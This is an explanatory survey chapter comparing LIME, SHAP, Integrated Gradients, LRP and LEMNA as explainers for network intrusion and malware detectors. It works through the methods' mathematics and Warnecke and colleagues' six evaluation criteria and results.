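# Comparing black-box explanation methods for intrusion detection classifiers

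## Intrusion detectors and how LIME and SHAP explain an alert

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network for unauthorised use by outsiders or existing account holders. Traditional systems rely on intruders behaving noticeably differently from legitimate users, and detect the difference with fixed rules or statistical thresholds. Many newer systems instead use a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to separate attack traffic from ordinary traffic. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks are common choices. These classifiers label traffic without explaining why, and a person can't work out the reason by reading thousands of branches or weights.

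A post-hoc explanation method is a separate procedure that explains a classifier's decision after training. In security research, the explanation is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the decision. The two best-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), come from general machine learning research. Security researchers have since tested them against each other and against methods designed for neural networks, and different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), traces many such disagreements to mathematical choices that are built into each method and that users rarely see.

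### Flow records and alerts

An intrusion classifier usually takes a flow record as input, which is a row of numbers that summarises one network connection. The dataset description *KDD Cup 1999* defines a connection as a sequence of packets with a definite start and end, during which data pass between a source address and a target address under a known protocol. A program measures the connection and fills in the columns. The catalogue entry *CSE CIC IDS2018* lists the columns of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, which begin with the destination port, protocol, timestamp and duration. Packet counts in each direction follow, then the packets' total length, and then the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of packet length.

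The classifier takes such a row $x$ and computes a score $f(x)$, usually an estimated probability that the connection belongs to an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. Some classifiers also identify the type of attack by computing a score for each type, such as a port scan, which sends connection requests to many ports in search of a way in, or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine until it stops responding.

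A missed attack gives an intruder time to steal data or move to other machines. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and if the system blocks traffic automatically, it also cuts off a legitimate user. False alarms can far outnumber real ones because attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces a million flow records a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, and the classifier catches 99 of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The analysts then receive about 10,100 alerts, of which 99 are real. Raising the classifier's alert threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but it would also let more attacks through.

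Explanations may quickly show an analyst facing that queue whether an alert deserves an investigation. *XAI-IDS* (2024), a framework for explaining intrusion classifiers, bases much of its case on the time analysts would save. A second use concerns the classifier more than the alert. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, meaning confidence that it will behave reasonably once deployed. Trust in the model matters a good deal in security because opaque systems are hard to audit and to protect from attack, as Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. Having an explanation does not guarantee that it will serve either use. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature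 Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, cite studies of practitioners in which explanations had a place in security work only if they supported verification, investigation and later reasoning.

Comparisons of explainers mostly use public datasets, commonly NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15. According to IEEE's *NSL-KDD* page, Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues released that dataset in 2009 as a cleaned revision of the KDD Cup 1999 data, with 41 features for each connection and a label of either normal or one of four attack families. CIC-IDS-2017 holds about five days of traffic from a test network of 14 machines and four attacking machines, with synthetic activity in place of real users, according to the catalogue entry *CIC IDS2017*. El-Mahmoud and colleagues use both datasets alongside UNSW-NB15, another tabular benchmark, from the University of New South Wales. All such datasets have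 flaws that affect what a classifier learns from them, and the University of New Brunswick acknowledges that NSL-KDD may not represent real networks perfectly.

Three of the 41 NSL-KDD features are categorical: the protocol (3 possible values), the service (70) and the connection flag (11). Researchers commonly give each value its own column of zeros and ones, which turns the 41 features into 122 columns. An explainer then distributes credit over columns such as "the flag is S0", and an analyst has to add up the credit for all 11 flag columns to learn how much the flag mattered overall.

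### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a black-box explainer, which means that it only submits inputs to the classifier and collects the outputs. It assumes that even a complicated function may be nearly linear over a small region. LIME therefore fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one record, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. The procedure has four steps.

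1. LIME makes a large number of altered copies of the record $x$. Each copy keeps a random selection of the features and changes the others. In the version that Warnecke and colleagues describe, the changed entries become zero; El-Mahmoud and colleagues take as their standard version one that draws new values from a normal distribution.
2. It submits every copy $z$ to the classifier and stores the score $f(z)$.
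3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and the width $\sigma$ determines how fast the weight falls off.
4. It fits a linear model $g$ to the stored scores, so that errors on close copies count for more than errors on distant ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation:

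$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of linear models, and $z'$ is a row of zeros and ones that marks which features the copy $z$ kept. The sum measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. In the LIME experiments, it limits $g$ to $K$ features because a reader cannot take in hundreds of weights. Solving the problem exactly under this limit is impractical, so LIME first picks $K$ features with the lasso, a standard selection technique, and then computes their weights by least squares.

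This design has two weaknesses. First, the copies are random, so a second run on the same alert can yield different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME. Second, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They add that LIME can use the copies it already has to estimate how poorly the linear surrogate fits, and show the user the result.

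### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a coalition should divide what they earn together when some contribute more than others. In the application to classifiers the features are the players and the score is what they earn. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

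$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ if all the features are added in random order. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in the score when $i$ is added, over all possible orders.

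Suppose a detector looks for two signs of attack, A and B. It scores a connection 0.1 if it shows neither sign, 0.5 if it shows only A, 0.3 if it shows only B, and 0.9 if it shows both. Now suppose it raises an alert on a connection that shows both. If A is added first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If A is added after B, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The Shapley value of A is the average of these gains, 0.5. For B the gains are 0.2 and 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the total rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

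Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this exact sum local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature receive no credit, and that a feature never lose credit when the classifier changes to rely on it more. They proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add them up, only Shapley values satisfy all three requirements.

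The difficulty is the number of subsets. Two signs give four subsets; the 41 features of NSL-KDD give about 2.2 trillion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at roughly 20 features. KernelSHAP, a black-box explainer that Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, gets around this by sampling. It proceeds much as LIME does: it draws subsets, queries the classifier with the other features replaced, and fits a linear model by weighted least squares. It drops LIME's complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weight with

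$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite when no feature is present and when all are, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on those two queries. This is what forces the attributions to add up. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all the subsets returns the Shapley values themselves. With a sample of subsets it returns estimates, which carry sampling error.

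LIME's weights come with no such guarantee. For the two-sign detector, a LIME-style fit with a constant term gives A about 0.53 and B about 0.33 if the record with both signs has weight 1, the records with one sign have weight 0.5 and the record with neither has weight 0.25. (The exponential formula produces these record weights if the squared distance is the number of missing signs and $\sigma$ is about 1.2.) The values for A and B sum to about 0.87, more than the 0.8 by which the score rose.

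| Signs present | Detector's score | LIME-style weight | LIME-style surrogate | KernelSHAP weight | KernelSHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.88 | infinite | 0.9 |

Both methods use the detector's answers to the same four queries and differ here only in how they weight them. The LIME-style weights favour records close to the alert, where the other sign is present, so A's gain of 0.6 counts twice as much as its gain of 0.4, whereas the Shapley value weights the two gains equally. KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the detector exactly on the records with both signs or neither, but it is off by 0.1 on the records with a single sign, compared with about 0.04 for the LIME-style surrogate.

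A sign of attack in the example can simply be absent, but a flow record needs a value in every column, including packet count. By default, KernelSHAP fills the absent columns from reference data, regardless of the values in the columns it has kept. This is called the interventional choice. The conditional choice instead averages the classifier's output over the values that normally accompany the kept values. The two choices agree only when the features are independent, and those in a flow record are not, because longer connections tend to carry more packets and more packets mean more bytes.

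Interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ greatly. If a detector's score depends only on A, and B occurs in the network exactly when A does, the interventional values give all the credit to A. The conditional values split the credit evenly, even though the detector never uses B, because B's presence is as informative as A's. Sarpong and Commey consider interventional values useful for debugging a model and conditional values useful for measuring how informative a feature is in the data as it occurs. They recommend that researchers state in every study which kind they computed.

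TreeSHAP does not use sampling, and it works only on decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests and boosted trees. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the algorithm moves down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all possible feature subsets would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to enumerate them. Its computing time grows with $T L D^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the maximum number of leaves and $D$ the depth, whereas the time for enumeration doubles with each added feature. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, stress that the result has no estimation variability, so repeated runs give the same answer.

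TreeSHAP has two versions. One fills in absent features from reference data, and the other weights the tree's branches by the proportion of training records that followed each one. When features are correlated, each version calculates a different quantity exactly. Both are white-box explainers because they use the classifier's internal tree structure. Results reported for "SHAP" may therefore come from a sampled black-box estimate or an exact white-box calculation.

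### Explainers for neural networks

Neural networks have white-box explainers of their own. The most widely used of those that follow a path through the input space is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a row of zeros, and it moves in a straight line from the baseline to the record $x$. All along the way it measures the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a small change in each feature, and accumulates it:

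$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property the inventors call completeness. Security studies use the same word for whether an explainer can give a usable explanation for every input.

The two-sign detector can also be used to test Integrated Gradients if its score varies smoothly. Let $a$ and $b$ measure the strength of each sign from 0 to 1, and let the score be $0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab$, which reproduces all four values given earlier. From a baseline with neither sign, Integrated Gradients gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, the same as the Shapley values. From a baseline with A but not B, it gives A 0 and B 0.4. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar example and regard both answers as valid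 because they address different questions. The first answer shows how the alert differs from a connection with neither sign, and the second shows how it differs from one that already has A. The baseline needs careful choice for flow records because a row of zeros is hardly a typical connection.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the input features' shares add up to the score.

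DeepLIFT makes the same kind of backward pass but compares each unit's activation on the record with its activation on a reference input. Its attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the two inputs.

Sources disagree about whether LRP and DeepLIFT always give identical explanations for two networks that are wired differently but return identical scores on every input. Sarpong and Commey say they do under the methods' standard rules. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that they do not, citing a demonstration by Sundararajan and his co-authors. Integrated Gradients always gives such networks identical explanations, because it depends only on the gradients of the function they compute.

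### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against the habit of conflating the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

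An explanation that seems implausible may still be faithful to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME's explanation for one message listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but the training data supported the explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A method that favoured sensible-looking words would have hidden the classifier's reliance on irrelevant ones.

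The reverse case is more dangerous. An explanation for a traffic flood alert might rank the packet count first, which any analyst would accept. But if the classifier really relied on the one destination port that every flood in its training data used, the explanation creates confidence in a detector that will miss floods on other ports. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about settings where an explanation has legal consequences, say that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. The same reasoning applies to a security team deciding what to block.

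An explanation is useful to the extent that it improves the work of the person who reads it. A list of 122 exact attributions could be perfectly faithful and still not help someone with two minutes per alert. To measure usefulness, researchers have to observe people at work. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes the most demanding form, application-grounded evaluation, in which experts carry out real tasks in a real setting. Such studies are uncommon. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025, finds the field heavily skewed towards proxy measures that involve no people. The six criteria that Warnecke and colleagues drew up for security are also proxy measures.

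Faithfulness is hard to test, even though it concerns only the explanation and the classifier, because there is no record of the classifier's true reasons to compare an explanation with. The labels in a dataset record whether a connection was an attack, but not which features indicated the attack or which ones the classifier used. The classifier's parameters are a complete account of its computation, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that nothing short of that account could be completely faithful. But people cannot read that account, and it does not list how much each feature contributed.

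Even complete knowledge of a detector does not determine a single correct attribution. Four numbers fully describe the two-sign detector, yet the attributions for A and B came out as 0.5 and 0.3, 0.53 and 0.33, and 0 and 0.4. Starting from the quiet connection, A alone adds 0.4 and B alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The extra 0.2 appears only when both signs are present, so any method that must assign one number to each sign has to divide it by some convention. Sarpong and Commey state that there is no ground-truth attribution, and *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) reports the same for tabular data, the format of flow records.

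*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs artificial cases in which the right explanation is known in advance. Most studies instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the features an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. Each test makes its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore change from one task or model to the next. Even so, if changing a feature never alters the score, an explanation that names it as the classifier's main reason is wrong about the classifier, though it may reveal something about the data.

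## Six tests of explanation quality on malware and vulnerability detectors

In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues compared six explainers on four neural networks that detect malware or vulnerable code, and they presented the work at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020. Studies of intrusion detection have borrowed many criteria from this work. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025), for example, applies versions of them to classifiers of network traffic. None of the four original detectors reads network traffic, so the scores from those tests can't be used to predict how well an explainer will do on flow records. The definitions of the criteria still apply to traffic classifiers, but they have the same weaknesses there.

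Warnecke and colleagues began by checking whether the choice of explainer makes any difference. They took the $k$ features that each explainer ranked highest and computed the share that two lists have in common, the top-k overlap:

$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Here $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the two lists. An overlap of 1 means they contain the same features, and 0 means they share none. With $k = 10$, roughly the number of features an analyst might read, the lists differed considerably. On the vulnerable-code detector, every explainer gave a different top ten.

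### The detectors and the explainers

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors that together cover the three kinds of neural network common in security. Drebin+ and Mimicus+ are fully connected networks, the general-purpose type. DAMD is a convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring inputs. VulDeePecker is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time.

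| Detector | What it classifies | Input | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android apps | Thousands of yes-or-no features, such as requested permissions | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | PDF files | 135 features of the document's structure | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android apps | The app's raw bytecode, up to about 520,000 instructions | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

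The white-box explainers are Integrated Gradients, LRP and Gradients. Gradients is a simpler method that takes the gradient of the score at the record itself, without the path from a baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. The other three explainers, LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA, are black-box.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed the last of these, LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation), specifically for security. They wanted to explain a detector of malicious PDF files and a recurrent network that finds where functions begin in a compiled program, an early step in working out what an unknown program does. They objected that LIME assumes a nearly linear classifier around each input and treats features as independent. In compiled code, the meaning of a byte depends on the bytes next to it, and a recurrent network uses that dependence.

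LEMNA makes altered copies of the input as LIME does, by blanking out random subsets of features. It then fits a mixture of $K$ linear models to the classifier's answers instead of a single one:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=2}^{d} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

Each linear model has a weight $\pi_k$, a row of coefficients $\beta_k$ and a noise term $\epsilon_k$. The constraint, called the fused lasso, limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features, so neighbours tend to enter the explanation as a group. The fitting procedure starts from guessed values. It assigns every copy to one of the linear models, recalculates each model from the copies assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the result settles. LEMNA then picks the linear model that best matches the classifier near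 the input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

The threshold $S$ sets how strongly neighbours are tied together. Guo and colleagues used 0.0001 for compiled code and 10,000 for PDF files, whose features they considered relatively independent. At 10,000 the constraint has practically no effect, so LEMNA reduces to the mixture of linear models.

### Descriptive accuracy

Descriptive accuracy is a removal test. A program deletes the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest, submits the altered input to the detector and records the new score for the class $c$ that the detector originally chose:

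$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

The features are numbered by their rank in the explanation. If the explanation has found the features that mattered, the score falls quickly as $k$ grows. Warnecke and colleagues averaged the scores over many inputs, plotted them against $k$ and summarised each curve by the area under it, so a smaller area indicates a better explanation. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+ they set deleted features to zero. For DAMD they replaced deleted instructions with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker they replaced each deleted token's numerical code with a row of zeros.

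| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

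Integrated Gradients has the smallest mean area, and LRP is close behind. Much of their lead over LIME comes from DAMD, where they were the only explainers to have a real effect on the detector's output. Without DAMD, the mean is 0.409 for Integrated Gradients and 0.469 for LIME, and LIME is marginally ahead on VulDeePecker. Access to the network's internals did not guarantee a good result, since Gradients did slightly worse on average than LIME.

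Warnecke and colleagues found that LIME outperformed LEMNA on all four detectors, but Guo and colleagues, who invented LEMNA, had found that it beat LIME by a wide margin on both of their tasks. Both groups tested explanations by blanking out the top features, and both included a PDF detector with the same 135 features. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three linear models, where Guo and colleagues used six. Guo and colleagues reported that LEMNA is not sensitive to such settings, which would make the number of models an unlikely cause, but neither group compared the two versions directly.

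A more general problem is that the test must replace a deleted feature with some value, and the choice of value can decide which explanation does best. The two-sign detector introduced earlier gives a connection with both signs a score of 0.9. Setting A to zero lowers the score to 0.3 and setting B to zero lowers it to 0.5, so an explanation that ranks A first does better on the test. Integrated Gradients ranks A first from a baseline with neither sign, but ranks B first from a baseline that already has A. If the test replaced deleted features with their values in that second baseline, replacing A would leave the score at 0.9 and replacing B would lower it to 0.5, so the explanation that ranks B first would do better.

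Warnecke and colleagues mention a row of zeros as a possible baseline for Integrated Gradients, and their test also replaces deleted features with zeros. This match may make the method look better than it is. But it can't fully explain the lead over LIME and SHAP, because by their account both of those also set features to zero when they make altered copies of an input. All of these zeroed inputs may also be impossible in practice, a problem that is more acute for network traffic.

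Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, gave the top-ranked features random values instead of zeros. They compared post-hoc explainers with XSEC, their own network, which produces an explanation with each prediction, on five security datasets. Occlusion, which Warnecke and colleagues had not included, did best in this version of the removal test, ahead of Integrated Gradients. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a fixed value and uses the change in the output as that feature's attribution, so it needs no access to the network's internals.

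Their comparison also lacks a random ranking of features, which Guo and colleagues used. The score will eventually fall whichever features a program deletes, so a random ranking is needed to measure how much of the fall is due to the explanation. SHAP's area of 0.966 on DAMD is close to what an explainer would get if its choices had no effect, but that is hard to say of its 0.565 on Mimicus+.

### Sparsity

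An analyst can't investigate hundreds of features for one file, so Warnecke and colleagues also measured how many features receive attributions clearly different from zero. They scaled each explanation's attributions to lie between −1 and 1, made a normalised histogram $h$ of them and calculated the mass around zero, the share of attributions no larger than $r$ in either direction:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

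If most attributions are close to zero, the curve rises steeply at the start and the area under it approaches 1. A feature whose scaled attribution has size $s$ falls inside every window wider than $s$, so it adds $1 - s$ to the area before averaging. The area is therefore 1 minus the average size of the scaled attributions.

The mean areas were 0.886 for Integrated Gradients, 0.873 for LRP, 0.867 for Gradients, 0.772 for LIME, 0.757 for SHAP and 0.612 for LEMNA. With the largest attribution scaled to 1, the average feature's attribution was about 0.11 under Integrated Gradients and 0.39 under LEMNA. LEMNA's area is low partly because its fused lasso spreads credit over neighbouring features. In one malicious app, 14 instructions had scaled attributions above 0.2 under LRP, compared with 2,048 under LEMNA.

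Scores from detectors with different numbers of features are hard to compare, because every irrelevant feature that correctly gets zero credit raises the area. Integrated Gradients scored 0.999 on DAMD, but at that score, an explanation of an app with 520,000 instructions could still give 520 of them full credit. Shreekumar and colleagues similarly note that this measure treats an explanation with 10 features out of 100 as being as sparse as one with 50 out of 500, although people find the shorter one far easier to read.

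The ranking of the explainers did not replicate either. Shreekumar and colleagues found that LEMNA gave the sparsest explanations on the three datasets where they could run it, with an area of 0.970 on PDF malware, but that these explanations were generally less faithful. An explainer that attributes a prediction entirely to one irrelevant feature would be almost perfectly sparse, so a sparsity score means little without a removal test.

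### Completeness and empty explanations

Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method complete if it gives a usable explanation for every possible input. They count completeness as a security criterion because an attacker could exploit any gap by submitting files the explainer can't handle. White-box explainers are always complete because they calculate attributions directly from the network. Black-box explainers that rely on altered copies of the input can fail, and on Drebin+ they failed for most harmless apps.

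The cause is that the two classes respond differently when features are set to zero. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, such as permission to send text messages combined with calls that read the phone's identity. Setting those to zero changes the label to benign, so a malicious app's altered copies have a mix of labels, and the surrogate's coefficients can show which features made the difference. A benign app has few suspicious features, and setting features to zero cannot add any, so nearly all of its copies are still labelled benign. The surrogate, a linear model, is then fitted to hundreds of almost identical labels, so every coefficient is at or near zero and the explanation is empty. For one benign app that Warnecke and colleagues examined, SHAP returned only zeros, while Gradients highlighted the touchscreen, the app launcher and internet access.

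Ideally, about half of the copies should fall in the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% can be enough in some cases and counted how many inputs reached that level. On Drebin+, only 31% of benign apps did (their appendix gives 32.6% in its text and 24.2% in its table), compared with 97.1% of malicious apps, according to the same table. On DAMD, the figures were 5.9% for benign apps and 94.8% for malicious ones. The gap was narrower on Mimicus+ (73.5% and 98.9%) and VulDeePecker (90.5% and 99.8%).

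These figures count inputs that fall short of a threshold. Some of those inputs may still get a non-empty explanation, because a surrogate fitted to probabilities can pick up small changes in the score even when no copy changes class. The way the copies are made also matters, because an explainer that fills the changed entries with values from other apps, as KernelSHAP does by default, could switch suspicious features on as well as off.

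The failure barely affects an analyst who only reads alerts, because alerts come from samples the detector labels malicious. It matters more to someone investigating why the detector missed a malicious app. The detector labeled that app benign, and if it labels the altered copies benign too, a black-box explainer has no change in output from which to derive an explanation. Warnecke and colleagues advise using such explainers in security only where something else can compensate for missing explanations.

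### Stability

A stable explainer gives the same top features each time it runs on the same input. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times and measured the top-k overlap between runs, with $k = 10$ for most detectors and $k = 50$ for DAMD. The highest score by a black-box explainer on any detector was 0.480, by LIME on Drebin+, where SHAP scored 0.257. On DAMD, LIME scored 0.040, LEMNA 0.016 and SHAP 0.007, so two LIME runs shared an average of two of their top 50 instructions.

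The white-box explainers all scored 1.0 because they perform a fixed sequence of calculations. Any program that does this would get the same score, even one that listed the features in alphabetical order, so the test is informative only about explainers that use random numbers. Occlusion, which needs only the classifier's outputs and uses no random numbers, also scored 1.0 when Shreekumar and colleagues tested it. The instability of LIME and SHAP therefore comes from random sampling and is not inherent in black-box access.

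How unstable LIME and LEMNA are depends partly on how many copies they make. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 copies for every detector. That is more than three per feature on Mimicus+, but only about one per thousand features on the longest DAMD apps, which is far too few to determine the coefficients. Using more copies would raise the scores but take longer.

The number of features also affects the score, since two random lists of ten share more entries when there are fewer features. The expected overlap is 0.26 with 38 features and 0.07 with 135. Shreekumar and colleagues ran each explainer twice and obtained several scores above 0.5, mostly on datasets with few features. On a phishing dataset with 38 features, SHAP scored 0.771 and LIME 0.559. On intrusion data with 39 features, LEMNA scored 0.740, SHAP 0.532 and LIME 0.419. On PDF malware with 135 features, LIME scored 0.116, hardly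 better than chance. Warnecke and colleagues, however, measured 0.446 for LIME on a PDF detector with the same number of features.

### Efficiency and robustness

Warnecke and colleagues consider an explainer efficient if it doesn't delay an expert's normal work, but they set no specific time limit. They measured the following run times, in seconds per input, on an ordinary server processor:

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
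|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.0081 | 0.0000078 | 0.011 | 0.00076 |
| LRP | 0.0084 | 0.0000017 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.000054 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
| SHAP | 9.1 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| LEMNA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 690 | 6.1 |

LRP and Gradients were the fastest on nearly every detector because they need only one backward pass through the network. They can also process many inputs at once, which explains the microsecond times on Mimicus+. LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest app in the DAMD data. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that both Integrated Gradients and LRP take less than 50 milliseconds, but in their own measurements Integrated Gradients took longer than that on three of the four detectors. It was also slower than LIME on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker. However, the black-box times exclude creating the altered copies and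 submitting them to the detector, so this comparison favors LIME.

Robustness is the only one of the six criteria that Warnecke and colleagues did not test experimentally. An explainer is robust if an attacker can't separate its explanations from the classifier's decisions. They reviewed published attacks instead and gave all six explainers the lowest rating. Zhang and colleagues had shown how to alter an input so that a network misclassifies it while the explanation hardly changes. Dombrowski and colleagues had attacked white-box explainers by changing the explanation to one of their choice while keeping the classification. Slack and colleagues had attacked LIME and SHAP with a model that recognises the altered copies these explainers generate and answers them differently from real inputs.

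The attacks by Zhang and Dombrowski require the network's parameters, and the one by Slack requires control over how the system answers the explainer's queries. Attacks that make tiny changes to an image are also hard to apply to binary features or to program code that must still run. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that the threat is therefore difficult to assess. All six explainers have the same rating, so the criterion does not affect the ranking.

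### The recommendations and the copied detector

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for anyone with access to the neural network, such as the company that built the detector. They recommend LIME for those without access, such as an auditor examining a proprietary product or a customer of a remote service. They also claim in their summary that white-box explainers rank better on every criterion, which is too strong because LIME slightly outperforms Gradients in the removal test and is faster than Integrated Gradients.

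Warnecke and colleagues also suggest that an outsider could use white-box explainers by first copying the detector. The outsider submits many inputs, records the predictions and trains a new network to reproduce them. To test this, they trained copies of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ with one, two and three layers, explained them with LRP and compared the top ten features with those from the original. The overlap was about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+. They consider this better than the results of black-box explainers, though more than four of the ten features still differ on Mimicus+.

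On Drebin+, the copies' explanations agreed more with each other, at about 0.85, than with the original's. An outsider who saw several copies' explanations match could therefore easily overestimate how well they describe the real detector. The approach also requires unlimited queries, which a commercial service may not allow.

### What the explanations exposed in the data

Warnecke and colleagues also read many of the explanations by hand and found that the detectors relied partly on shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with attacks in general. Mimicus+ relied mainly on counts of JavaScript elements, which appear in 88% of the malicious PDF files and only about 6% of the benign ones. This is sensible because JavaScript is a common vehicle for attacks, but an attacker might evade the detector by hiding the JavaScript or not using it. Other influential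 features, such as the number of US letter-sized boxes in the document, have no plausible connection to malware.

VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which suggests that it had memorised peculiarities of its training code. It also cuts every snippet to 50 tokens, which in one example removed most of the line that sets up the buffer whose overflow it was supposed to detect. On Drebin+, the touchscreen, launcher and internet features counted towards a benign verdict, although they are common in malicious apps too. Its explanations for malware made more sense, giving high scores to the permission to send text messages, which one well-known malware family uses to run up charges on premium numbers.

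Warnecke and colleagues conclude that all four datasets contain such artifacts, but their examples for DAMD are all encouraging. In every sample of one malware family, LRP and Integrated Gradients picked out the same instruction sequence, which belonged to the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

### A later comparison

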